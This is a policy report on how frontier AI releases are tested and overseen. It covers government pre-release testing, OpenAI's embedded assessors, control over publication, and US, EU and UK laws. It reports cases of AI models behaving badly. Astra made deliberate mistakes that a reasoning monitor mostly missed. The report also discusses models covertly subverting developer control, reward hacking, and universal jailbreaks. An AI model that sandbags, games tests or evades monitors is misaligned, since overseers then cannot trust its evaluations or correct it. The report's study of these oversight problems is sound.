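In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until the US government had tested them. Politico first reported the request on September 24, and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A senior official told Politico that the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners got the models. The official gave a second reason, "Because they're American companies".

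Anthropic appeared to have complied with the request. It had not given UK AISI its Mythos 5.1 model, which it said was available only to a group of American organisations. It also said it was working with the government to widen access to partners at home and abroad. This was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to the institute, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, so it is hard to know how far the request caused either decision. OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg, and how it responded to the request is unknown.

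The security argument has some force, because a model that can find unknown flaws in widely used software is dangerous to share before somebody has fixed the worst of them, and each extra copy gives thieves another target. But the order of testing also affects how well anyone can judge the safeguards. If a developer has a model ready 40 days before launch and American agencies keep it to themselves for 30, UK AISI has ten days left. In 2025 its work on OpenAI's biological safeguards took months. OpenAI had also published that UK AISI found universal jailbreaks in every reported round of testing on GPT-5.6. A delay would therefore have taken time from the outside tester with the best public record of breaking safeguards and given it to agencies that might not be testing safeguards at all.

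The Telegraph reported on October 11 that the administration had dropped the request and that developers could again share models with UK AISI before release, according to *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story carried by The Straits Times. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters. The reported change allows companies to share models with UK AISI but doesn't require it, and it is unclear whether UK AISI ever received Mythos 5.1.

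### What a secret test can contribute

A secret test can still make a release safer. If officials learn that a model can break into a common operating system, they can get the system's flaws patched before criminals have the same tool. Developers can fix what the testers find, if the testers tell them. Testing in classified settings may also be better, because evaluators can compare a model's answers with secret knowledge of weapons or software flaws that no private red team has.

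An outsider gets much less from it. Unless the government steps in, the public sees the same thing whether the safeguards passed, failed or went untested: the developer releases the model. The fact that the government let a release go ahead is some evidence, but how much depends on what it tested. Take an outsider who starts out 70% confident in a model's safeguards. Suppose that whenever the government tests safeguards, it stops half of the bad ones and none of the good ones (invented figures, like the earlier ones). If the outsider knows that it tested these, a release should raise their confidence to

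0.70 / (0.70 + 0.30 × 0.5) ≈ 82%

If they think there is only a one in five chance that the test covered safeguards, bad ones get through 90% of the time, and the result is

0.70 / (0.70 + 0.30 × 0.9) ≈ 72%

Test results lose most of their value to outsiders who don't know what kind of test was run. The government could restore that value by stating, in one sentence per model, whether testers attacked the safeguards and whether they had the final configuration. This would not reveal the testers' methods or any flaws they found.

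There are good reasons to keep other things secret. A published benchmark would let developers train their models to do well on it, or to do badly and escape the threshold. It could also reveal which software flaws the NSA knows about. Details of an unrepaired jailbreak would help attackers, and companies would share less if their designs might leak. But the Congressional Research Service warns that gathering sensitive model details and threat data in federal systems carries its own security risk, because it creates a target. These reasons also don't obviously justify keeping the whole framework secret, since much of it should consist of procedures. Forlini could not establish whether the White House was protecting national security or avoiding outside input.

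### Outside assessors and published criteria

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that the Defense Department bring in federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as third-party assessors. The benchmark would stay classified. The paper objects that the NSA's director helps set the standard and then decides which models meet it, so nobody with the right expertise is in a position to catch a mistake. The research centres already have secure buildings and cleared staff, and limits on their outside work keep them from depending on AI developers for money. Government agencies would still make the final decision. The added step would take time and money, though the existing contracts should limit both.

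The other proposal is for NIST to publish criteria for becoming a trusted partner. A hospital network or a bank now can't tell whether it qualifies for early access, or why a competitor got it.

Both ideas are practical, and the second could go ahead almost at once. But the assessors would be more independent of the developers than of the government, because the Defense Department sponsors several of these centres and includes the NSA. They would also be checking whether a model is dangerous enough to count as covered. To help judge whether its safeguards are good enough, they would have to attack those safeguards too, and somebody would have to publish at least the outcome.

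### Reporting jailbreaks to the government

The administration has since turned to what happens after testing. In October its AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told companies they must disclose and fix security incidents involving their models. It called this a national security obligation but specified no penalties, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026). *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, is to build a system to warn the government early of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks.

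Officials could learn more about safeguards from reports of jailbreaks in real use than from a benchmark of hacking ability, because the reports would show which protections failed against actual attackers and how quickly the developer responded. The reports would be most useful if the government could compare companies, and if companies that reported more than their rivals did not regret it. It is undecided whether the public will see even the totals. The task force adopted its charter on October 15 and commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). The task force's 120 days end on February 12, 2027.

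## Outside assessors working inside OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, OpenAI announced that four private organisations would send staff to examine its models from inside the company. The assessors can see training records and unreleased models that outsiders rarely see. But they will mostly study whether models might act against OpenAI's intentions, rather than whether safeguards stop people misusing a released model.

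Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" to the company's systems. The promise followed the attack on Hugging Face and a similar pledge from Anthropic, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Testers had their own reasons for wanting this access. They had usually received a finished model shortly before launch, but the Hugging Face incident arose much earlier in development, as Apollo Research points out in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Testing a finished model also can't show whether a company's monitors cover every place where its staff use the model.

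### What the four groups examine

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the assessors.

| Assessor | Main question | Access or staffing |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Do models covertly work against their developers, and would OpenAI notice? | Six people for four months |
| Goodfire | What is happening inside models during training? | Researchers using Goodfire's own analysis platform |
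| METR | Did OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run produce misaligned behaviour that its own checks missed? | Saved versions of the model, records of training and tests, monitoring records |
| Transluce | Do OpenAI's alignment tests catch deception, manipulation and reward hacking? | Six weeks with a handful of models, at least one of them internal-only |

Apollo will assess four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' control, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable. OpenAI's tests of Astra already cast doubt on the last claim, because a monitor reading Astra's reasoning missed most of the model's deliberate mistakes.

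METR can set its own priorities within the training run it examines. It has also preliminarily agreed to assess OpenAI's monitors, which it stress-tested in an earlier exercise. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will review OpenAI's tests for gaps. Those tests should catch behaviours such as reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without properly doing the task.

Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models, differs from the other assessors because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. They will use its findings to make improvements, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the extra help but thinks it looks like contract work.

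None of these tasks involves trying to bypass ChatGPT's filters to get help with a weapon. OpenAI says the assessments cover "safeguards", by which it means safeguards for models during training and internal use.

The work could still change a verdict on misuse, because evidence that a model deliberately fails tests would give the SAG a reason to distrust the scores in its Capabilities Reports.

Embedded staff could also test protections against misuse directly. When UK AISI received a misconfigured version of GPT-5.5, a red team working inside OpenAI could have asked for a working one the same day and retried the six-hour jailbreak. Such a team would need to be there in the last days before launch, when OpenAI finalizes the filters, whereas Apollo's work has to start much earlier.

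### Scope, premises and disputes

OpenAI's protocols cover scoping, a secure on-site environment, dispute resolution, discussions with employees, conflicts of interest and publication. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains how most of them work for one assessor.

Transluce can ask for more access as it works, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions, which makes it more embarrassing for OpenAI to refuse.

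Transluce's assessors work on OpenAI's premises, with devices and workspace that OpenAI provides. OpenAI lets Transluce use some of its own tools and tests on the available models. OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems. These are sensible things to check, but the approval requirement gives OpenAI a say in who reviews it.

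If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it first goes to its contact at the company. It can then appeal to executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, the board committee that can halt a release. If that process fails, Transluce can raise its concerns with the committee directly. Transluce mentions no arbitrator from outside OpenAI and its foundation.

Transluce's published terms do not specify who can end the pilot early. In practice, OpenAI could stop the work at any time, since it controls the building, the devices and the models.

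### Talking to staff

Employees can tell an assessor which tests a team dropped or which warnings nobody followed up on. But NPR reports that Apollo can talk freely only to people OpenAI has approved in advance. If any other employee approaches Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive.

That rule is hardest on employees with the most to say, such as someone who thinks their manager has hidden a problem and may not want the company to know they spoke to an assessor. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list, but asking also means telling the company.

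Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees. She also objected that none of them could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. An employee without Slack would struggle to do their job, so "employee-like" is a poor description of this access. Transluce likewise writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

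Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests that the information is correct or Apollo confirms it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

Attestation has some advantages for readers. A casual remark over lunch may be wrong, and a company takes a bigger risk by formally confirming a false statement than an engineer does by misremembering. But if a remark is true, damaging and impossible to prove from the records Apollo can see, OpenAI could refuse to confirm it. Readers would then learn only that OpenAI had refused to confirm something.

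### Money and other conflicts of interest

Transluce and its staff accept no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, though OpenAI covers computing costs. According to The Next Web, Anthropic pays its first embedded evaluator, Faculty, the AI arm of Accenture.

Refusing payment removes one source of pressure on an assessor, but an assessor that hopes to be invited back still has a reason to avoid offending its host. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader access, but have not finalised the details.

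Assessors' past and possible future relationships with OpenAI matter too. Apollo has previously worked with OpenAI to stress-test training meant to prevent scheming, which makes its staff well qualified but also familiar colleagues. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire is evidently willing to disappoint OpenAI, but an assessor whose owners might one day sell to the developer has an unusually large conflict of interest.

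OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which restrict how soon someone can move between two jobs. A cooling-off period that stops assessors from joining OpenAI soon after reviewing it gives them less reason to write a gentle report in the hope of a job. One that stops them from moving to a rival mainly protects OpenAI's secrets. Brundage and colleagues want restrictions on moves in both directions.

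Developers have pressed to protect their secrets. Reuters reported in October that OpenAI and Anthropic both feared embedded reviewers would take secrets to competitors, according to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026). Ideas under discussion included having company staff watch the reviewers and banning reviewers from working at two developers at once. Such a ban would protect secrets but make it harder for an assessor to notice that one company's safeguards are much weaker than another's.

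### Who can redact or delay a report

Those negotiations were mainly about control over publication. Both companies had said in September that reviewers should be free to publish their main findings, but two people told Reuters that until at least October 5 both wanted strict control over what was published. OpenAI replied that it wanted only to remove secret details, not to approve whole reports, and that reviewers could tell readers about large cuts.

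The terms that assessors have described vary considerably:

| Developer | Assessor and work | Developer's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Several developers | METR's report on risks inside AI companies, early 2026 | Each developer approved which of its non-public information METR could disclose |
| OpenAI | METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Communications and legal staff had to approve the post |
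| OpenAI | Apollo's embedded pilot | Can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| OpenAI | Transluce's embedded pilot | Can request redactions of non-public information; no published results on internal-only models |
| Anthropic | Firms it has worked with before | The firms decide what to publish, according to Anthropic |
| Anthropic | New firms | Anthropic reviews and signs off reports while they learn how its models work |

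The first row comes from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. For the second, METR (2026) noted the approval requirement at the top of its post on GPT-5.6 Sol, so readers at least knew OpenAI could have blocked the post. Apollo and Transluce have better terms than METR had in June, since neither says OpenAI can reject a whole report.

Some of Anthropic's terms for established evaluators are less generous than it says. They allowed the company to veto METR's first review of the August Risk Report.

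In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research describes the right to explain what is missing, which it calls "meta-transparency", as essential to the pilot. A redaction can remove the evidence for a conclusion and make the conclusion look unsupported. If Apollo can say that OpenAI removed its strongest evidence, readers can take that into account, although they still have to trust Apollo about how strong the evidence was.

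Transluce also can't publish results about any model that OpenAI uses only internally, though it will study at least one. This restriction is harder to work around than the other. OpenAI says the programme focuses on training and internal use, so the ban covers some of the most relevant findings. Transluce doesn't say whether it may publish those findings if OpenAI later releases the model.

OpenAI can also delay publication. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), the seven principles OpenAI set out for assessors in September included time to fix problems before a report appears. Computer security researchers who find a flaw usually give the company time to repair it, too. Such a delay makes sense for a working jailbreak, which criminals could copy, but less sense for a finding that OpenAI's tests overlook deception, because no attacker benefits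 from reading that. Transluce says that OpenAI gets its report in advance but doesn't state a time limit, and a delay without a limit can effectively block publication.

### Whether a finding could stop a release

An assessor who finds something alarming has to persuade OpenAI's leadership, or the board and its Safety and Security Committee, to act. Transluce's agreement gives it no vote and does not require OpenAI to delay a launch until Transluce has finished.

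The agreement does give Transluce a direct route to the committee, which will receive the complete, unredacted findings. This may be its most valuable term, because the part-time committee now has at least one source of evidence that doesn't come from the people who want to launch.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if the findings carry little weight in decisions. A stronger arrangement would require OpenAI to respond to serious findings in writing before a launch. The committee could ask for that without giving assessors a veto, and the public could later see whether OpenAI had responded to the findings.

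### The dispute over Apollo's access

Less than three weeks after the announcement, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, publicly complained that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training", according to *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026). OpenAI had announced that in the first of two stages, Apollo would get access to selected public and unreleased models, training data, records of changes to training, and monitoring systems.

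Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo". He was also disappointed that Apollo had tried to influence the decision while talks continued. The word "initial" may mean that OpenAI planned to widen the access later, whereas Meinke was describing the whole assessment. Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing the agreement or the messages between OpenAI and Apollo. The talks were still going on in early December.

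Nightingale sided with Apollo. It wrote in a memo that the access was "insufficient to assess the claims scoped for Apollo's assessment". The logic behind this is sound if Meinke's description is accurate. Finding one part of training that rewards subversion would disprove the claim that training did not encourage it, but finding nothing in one part would barely support the claim. Suppose that an outsider sees a 30% chance that a fault exists somewhere, that it is equally likely to be in any of ten parts of training, and that Apollo always finds it if it looks in the right part. After a clean result from one part, the chance that a fault exists is

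(0.30 × 0.9) / (0.70 + 0.30 × 0.9) = 0.27 / 0.97 ≈ 28%

The figures are invented, but they illustrate how little four months of skilled work could achieve with the wrong scope. Readers of a headline that Apollo had found no problem would think the work had achieved far more.

Apollo had already said that the terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). It took part anyway, presumably because some access seemed better than none. The complaint is evidence of Apollo's independence, since an assessor eager to please OpenAI would have kept quiet. Chen's reply shows that speaking out can strain the relationship that the access depends on.

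OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation existed yet and that it expected to deepen these relationships over time. Mowshowitz is pleased that the programme exists, since nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but notes that the announcement does not mention Altman's September promise. He hopes the programme is a first step towards keeping that promise but worries that it is a retreat from it.

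### Measured against the four assurance levels

The four AI Assurance Levels that Brundage and colleagues proposed in January 2026 are a more precise standard than "employee-like" access. Staff from Apollo, METR and Transluce were among the paper's many authors, so the assessors know what access they lack.

| Level | What it requires of an audit | How OpenAI's pilots compare |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Conclusions mainly about a particular system, with heavy reliance on information from the company | The pilots should reach this on the subjects they cover |
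| 2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a view of risk across the company | They offer some of the information, but each has a narrow scope |
| 3 | Fewer assumptions taken on trust, and a wide examination of systems, processes and risks | OpenAI still decides what the assessors can examine |
| 4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Out of reach, as it is for everyone |

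Brundage and colleagues recommend level one as a baseline for frontier AI and level two as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Access to raw model reasoning, unreleased models and safety case documents goes beyond what outside testers usually get, and helps bring the pilots closer to level two. The attestation rule moves them further from it, because Apollo may have to rely on OpenAI's word for things it learns from staff. The four reports together won't amount to a company-wide audit, because none of the assessors is assigned to examine how OpenAI makes its release decisions.

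The paper also recommends that audits across the industry cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, information security, and social harms such as addiction to AI. OpenAI's pilots are almost entirely about unintended behaviour. They provide no assurance about misuse at any level, however much the assessors' access improves.

### What happened when pollution auditors stopped depending on their clients

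The best evidence on how to make auditors honest comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Certain industrial plants there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year test, conducted with the regulator, of a different system.

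They randomly put 233 of 473 plants under the new rules and left the other 240 as they were. The 233 plants no longer chose their auditors, who were assigned at random and paid a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent staff revisited a random sample of plants to repeat the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings proved accurate.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the dust and soot from their chimneys. Repeat measurements put the true figure at 59%. Auditors had reported many plants as just under the limit when they were over it. If every violation they did report was real, the chance that a plant with a clean report was actually clean was

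0.41 / 0.93 ≈ 44%

Someone who knew how common violations were but had never seen the report would have said 41%. Plants were paying for audits that gave the regulator almost no information.

The new rules made auditors about 80% less likely to pass a plant that was over the limit. The plants also reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, presumably because they expected the regulator to learn the truth. Since the researchers changed several rules together, the experiment can't show how much each one contributed.

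In OpenAI's programme, as in the old system, the company under review chose the reviewers. A central fund could pay AI assessors, and an independent body could assign them. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar body, an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation and whose standards would need government approval. Random assignment would be harder than in Gujarat because few organisations have the skills, and some of those already work closely with particular developers.

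Repeat measurement would transfer well to jailbreak tests. A second team can check in hours whether a known jailbreak still works on the final configuration, if the developer keeps an exact copy of what it released. Suppose the second team repeats one test in ten, chosen at random, and always spots a false result. An assessor who had falsified 20 results would go undetected with probability 0.9^20, or about 12%.

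But a pollution auditor compares a reading with a legal limit set by someone else. Two honest assessors can agree that an expert needs seven hours to break a model's safeguards and still disagree about whether seven hours is enough. Repeating the test won't settle that disagreement, and nobody can pay a bonus for accuracy without a correct answer to compare against. Gujarat's regulator could also punish plants that broke the limit, whereas OpenAI's assessors can only report to OpenAI and, as far as their agreements allow, to the public.

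Assigning assessors independently would still help with the part of an assessment that depends on judgement. Assessors differ in how much risk they will tolerate, and a developer that chooses its own could pick the most tolerant one.

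## What laws and bills say about who decides

Outside assessors can report what they find, but usually only a law gives anyone outside the company power over a release. California, New York and the European Union have passed laws on frontier AI. Under each, the developer is the first to judge whether its safeguards are sufficient, and it can release a model without a regulator's approval. Of the three, only the EU has given a public authority broad power to reverse the developer's judgement, mainly once the model is on the market.

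| Law | Who judges the safeguards | Standard | When the government acts | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The developer | The developer's published framework | After a violation | Seek up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | The developer | The developer's published framework | After a violation | Seek up to $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation |
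| EU AI Act, with its Code of Practice | The developer, then the European Commission if it investigates | Risk must be acceptable, under criteria the developer sets | Mostly after release | Demand more safeguards, restrict or withdraw the model, fine the developer |

### Publish a framework and follow it

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, and to follow it. They must describe how they apply national and international standards and industry best practice, and review the framework at least once a year, according to Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025). Every frontier developer, large or small, must also publish a transparency report before releasing a new or substantially modified model. The state's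 Attorney General can seek penalties if a developer fails to publish a required document, makes false statements about risk or breaks its own framework, according to Data Privacy + Security Insider's *AI at the Frontier* (2025).

The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) never requires the Attorney General to determine that a model's safeguards are sufficient. Its findings refer to building "a robust and transparent evidence environment", and the law is better suited to that than to stopping a bad release.

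OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is meant to satisfy both SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice, covers single incidents that could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in losses. OpenAI therefore has to account for much smaller disasters than those in its Preparedness Framework. But the thresholds for dangerous capabilities are nearly unchanged. The tier for helping novices make known biological weapons and the top tier for hacking repeat the Preparedness Framework's High and Critical definitions almost word for word. OpenAI also still decides for itself whether the remaining risk is acceptable, after allowing for "appropriate safety margins" that it does not quantify.

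*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, explains the reasoning behind SB 53. Companies have much of the technical expertise, so they design the protections and disclose their evidence, and government bodies check the claims. Lawmakers can then use that evidence to write better rules, instead of guessing now or waiting until something goes badly wrong. A year after the law passed, California still had to settle some basic questions, such as which companies it should cover, how detailed a framework should be and how officials should sort through incident reports.

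The level of detail in a company's promises matters most for judging safeguards. A promise of "appropriate testing" is much harder to break than a promise of 40 hours of expert attack on the final configuration. If the state can only punish broken promises, the company that promises least runs the least legal risk. xAI's commitment to release models whose risks "are determined to be acceptable" would be very hard to violate. A developer can also weaken its framework if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

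Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement would depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. By that account, "trust but verify" overstates how much the law verifies. Singer and colleagues themselves write that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models.

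Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* is more hopeful, arguing that quarterly summaries to regulators and compulsory incident reports create continuing oversight, and that the law turns debates about catastrophic risk into a duty of care that regulators and courts can evaluate. The summaries should help officials notice problems, but the claim about a duty of care goes too far, because a company that follows a weak framework has not obviously broken the law. The public will learn less than officials, because the state's yearly reports on incidents and whistleblower complaints, which start in 2027, will contain only anonymised totals. Readers will not be able to use them to judge a particular release.

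The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have forbidden large developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A court applying that ban would have had to decide whether the model's safeguards were good enough. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it. The amended version drops the ban and follows SB 53 closely. From January 2027, large developers must publish a framework, follow it and report serious incidents within 72 hours. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them, but it will not approve releases.

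### Keeping a promise and having good safeguards

Suppose a developer's framework requires outside experts to attack the final configuration for 20 hours and requires the developer to fix any universal jailbreak they find. The experts find none, the developer launches the model, and a criminal finds a universal jailbreak after 25 hours. An auditor checking compliance would correctly report that the developer had followed its framework, even though the safeguards might have been inadequate.

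A developer could also break SB 53 without endangering anyone, if it skipped a test it had promised but released a model with excellent protections. The state would still have good reason to punish the developer, because outsiders rely on those promises.

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026 before UK AISI could verify the final safeguards. An auditor who compared the release with OpenAI's Preparedness Framework might still have found nothing wrong, because the framework makes outside testing largely optional.

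Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* recommends that outside assurance cover both whether developers follow the standards and whether the standards work. Without the second check, a regulator could fully enforce an inadequate framework. Compliance can be checked using the framework and the company's records, but checking adequacy requires people who can attack the safeguards and a standard for how well those safeguards must hold. The paper also recommends a clearly defined procedure for restricting or pausing a dangerous model.

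### The European Commission's second look

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which include large-scale help with weapons and cyberattacks. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined, but a company that does not sign must show compliance in some other way.

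Under the Code, a developer sets criteria for acceptable risk and decides before release whether the model meets them. If it does not, the developer must add safeguards or hold the model back. The developer also sends the Commission's AI Office a report on the model, normally by the time of release, but does not have to wait for an answer.

The Code calls for qualified, independent outside evaluators to test each model for systemic risks, in addition to the developer's own tests. Its rules on evaluation also cover how well safeguards work and whether people can get around them, so the outsiders should be examining more than the model's raw abilities. There are two exceptions:

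- The developer can show that the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process.
- The developer looked early for qualified evaluators and could not appoint any. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The exception for similar models avoids repeating months of work for a minor update. It should rarely cover a big advance, because the developer has to show that the new model is no more capable in the relevant ways. But safeguards can get worse even if the model is no more capable. OpenAI has to retrain some of GPT-5.6's classifiers for each new version of the model, and a developer that skips outside testing is less likely to find out if the new classifiers are weaker.

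The other exception may matter more at the moment, since few organisations can do this work. Although it would be unreasonable to ban a model because no good red team was available, the exception lets the developer decide how much the missing test should count against its own product.

Even when the evaluators test a model, they have no say in whether it is released. A developer could arrange an outside test, learn that experts had found a universal jailbreak, and still judge the risk acceptable, much as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6.

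The Commission can disagree with that judgement. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require access to the model, including its source code. If an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can require more safeguards. It can also restrict a model's availability in the EU, or have the developer withdraw or recall it. These powers let the Commission judge whether safeguards are adequate, an authority that neither California nor New York has given its officials.

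The fines are larger as well. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. SB 53's main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. For a company with $20 billion, the Californian maximum for one violation is

1 million / 20,000 million = 0.005% of a year's revenue

whereas 3% would be $600 million. A company might accept the first as a cost of launching on time.

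The main weakness of withdrawing a model after release is that it can come too late. If a jailbroken model helps somebody design a weapon in its first week on the market, a later withdrawal cannot undo that help. A European restriction would also leave the model on sale elsewhere, so attackers outside Europe could still use it.

### Rules for the assessors in California

Two other California bills cover the people who assess AI. SB 813 would set up a process for designating independent organisations qualified to assess AI risks. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register and meet rules on independence, transparency and accountability. Both had passed the legislature by September 9, 2026, and were on their way to Governor Gavin Newsom, according to *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). In that post, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, endorsed both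 bills. OpenAI had previously declined to support some of the bills it endorsed that day, but changed its mind because of the recent jump in AI abilities.

As Lehane describes them, the bills would make assessors more trustworthy but would not give them a say over releases. They could make it harder for a developer to hire a sympathetic, unqualified assessor and call the assessment independent. OpenAI would prefer national requirements, partly because assessors need secure access to very sensitive information and a single federal standard could govern that access.

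### Hazard levels and resident examiners

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an anonymous proposal that circulated in Washington in November, would have federal agencies set the standard instead of the company. NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would together define AI hazard levels covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI, with required safeguards for each level. The agencies would have six months to publish the levels.

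Federal examiners would then work inside the companies that develop the most advanced models, as they do at large banks and nuclear plants. They would have full access to models and facilities, and would test during development whether the safeguards matched each model's hazard level. Unlike UK AISI with GPT-5.5, a resident examiner could get the final configuration as soon as it was ready, without an invitation.

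The proposal is much less clear about what happens if an examiner finds the safeguards inadequate. It doesn't expressly give anyone the power to block a release. Its section on consequences mostly concerns AI for military and intelligence missions, where companies that knowingly hide serious risks could face civil penalties. An examiner might therefore have no formal way to stop an ordinary product launch. The proposal would still be an advance, because the government would at least set the standard, but it should specify who makes the final decision.

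### The bills in Congress

Congress has been moving towards giving the government power to block unsafe AI models. In September, senators were considering a draft bill that would let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). This would put the burden of proof on developers, which hold most of the evidence. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reports that the draft would also have let the government block such models and would have overridden state AI laws. In October, Senator Maria Cantwell proposed compulsory safety standards and continuous independent testing, according to Stiffler's *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI* (2026).

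Three detailed bills existed by early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

| Bill | Sponsors | Who tests | Control over release |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy | Government evaluators inside the companies | The commerce secretary can block a model that seems unacceptably dangerous |
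| MONITOR Act | Senator Schiff | Independent verification organisations | A developer needs approval before release |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Representative Trahan | Independent verification organisations | The government can block dangerous models |

Of these, only the MONITOR Act would create a full licensing system. Under the other two, a release would go ahead unless the government blocked it. This difference matters most when the regulator is short of staff, because a backlog would delay every model under licensing but let models through under the other two.

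The SAFE AI Act is clearer about the standard. It would require models to meet safety requirements set by the government, while the FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. An earlier version of the FRONTIER Act, described in the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), would have required developers to publish a framework meeting certain minimum requirements and undergo a yearly compliance audit. If officials can block models without a binding standard, they have a great deal of discretion. They could stop a dangerous release that no rule covered, but developers would struggle to know in advance what would satisfy them.

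Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. Their main criticism is that most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, though the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. In 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and Astra to the public about 67 days apart on average. At that rate, it would release about eight more major models before most of the measures took effect.

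Some large companies now support compulsory rules. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) calls for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release, and for governments to set safety standards that build on existing industry practices. Lehane also asks for mandatory national requirements, but only for the few companies that build the most capable systems. Neither position necessarily means that a failed test should stop a release, and a developer can sincerely want a rule while hoping to shape it.

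### Britain's voluntary system

Britain has the most experienced government testers, but no law requires developers to let them test their models. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended the voluntary system in evidence to Parliament on July 8, 2026, but did not rule out legislation, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). He noted that UK AISI already received early access to recent major models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI.

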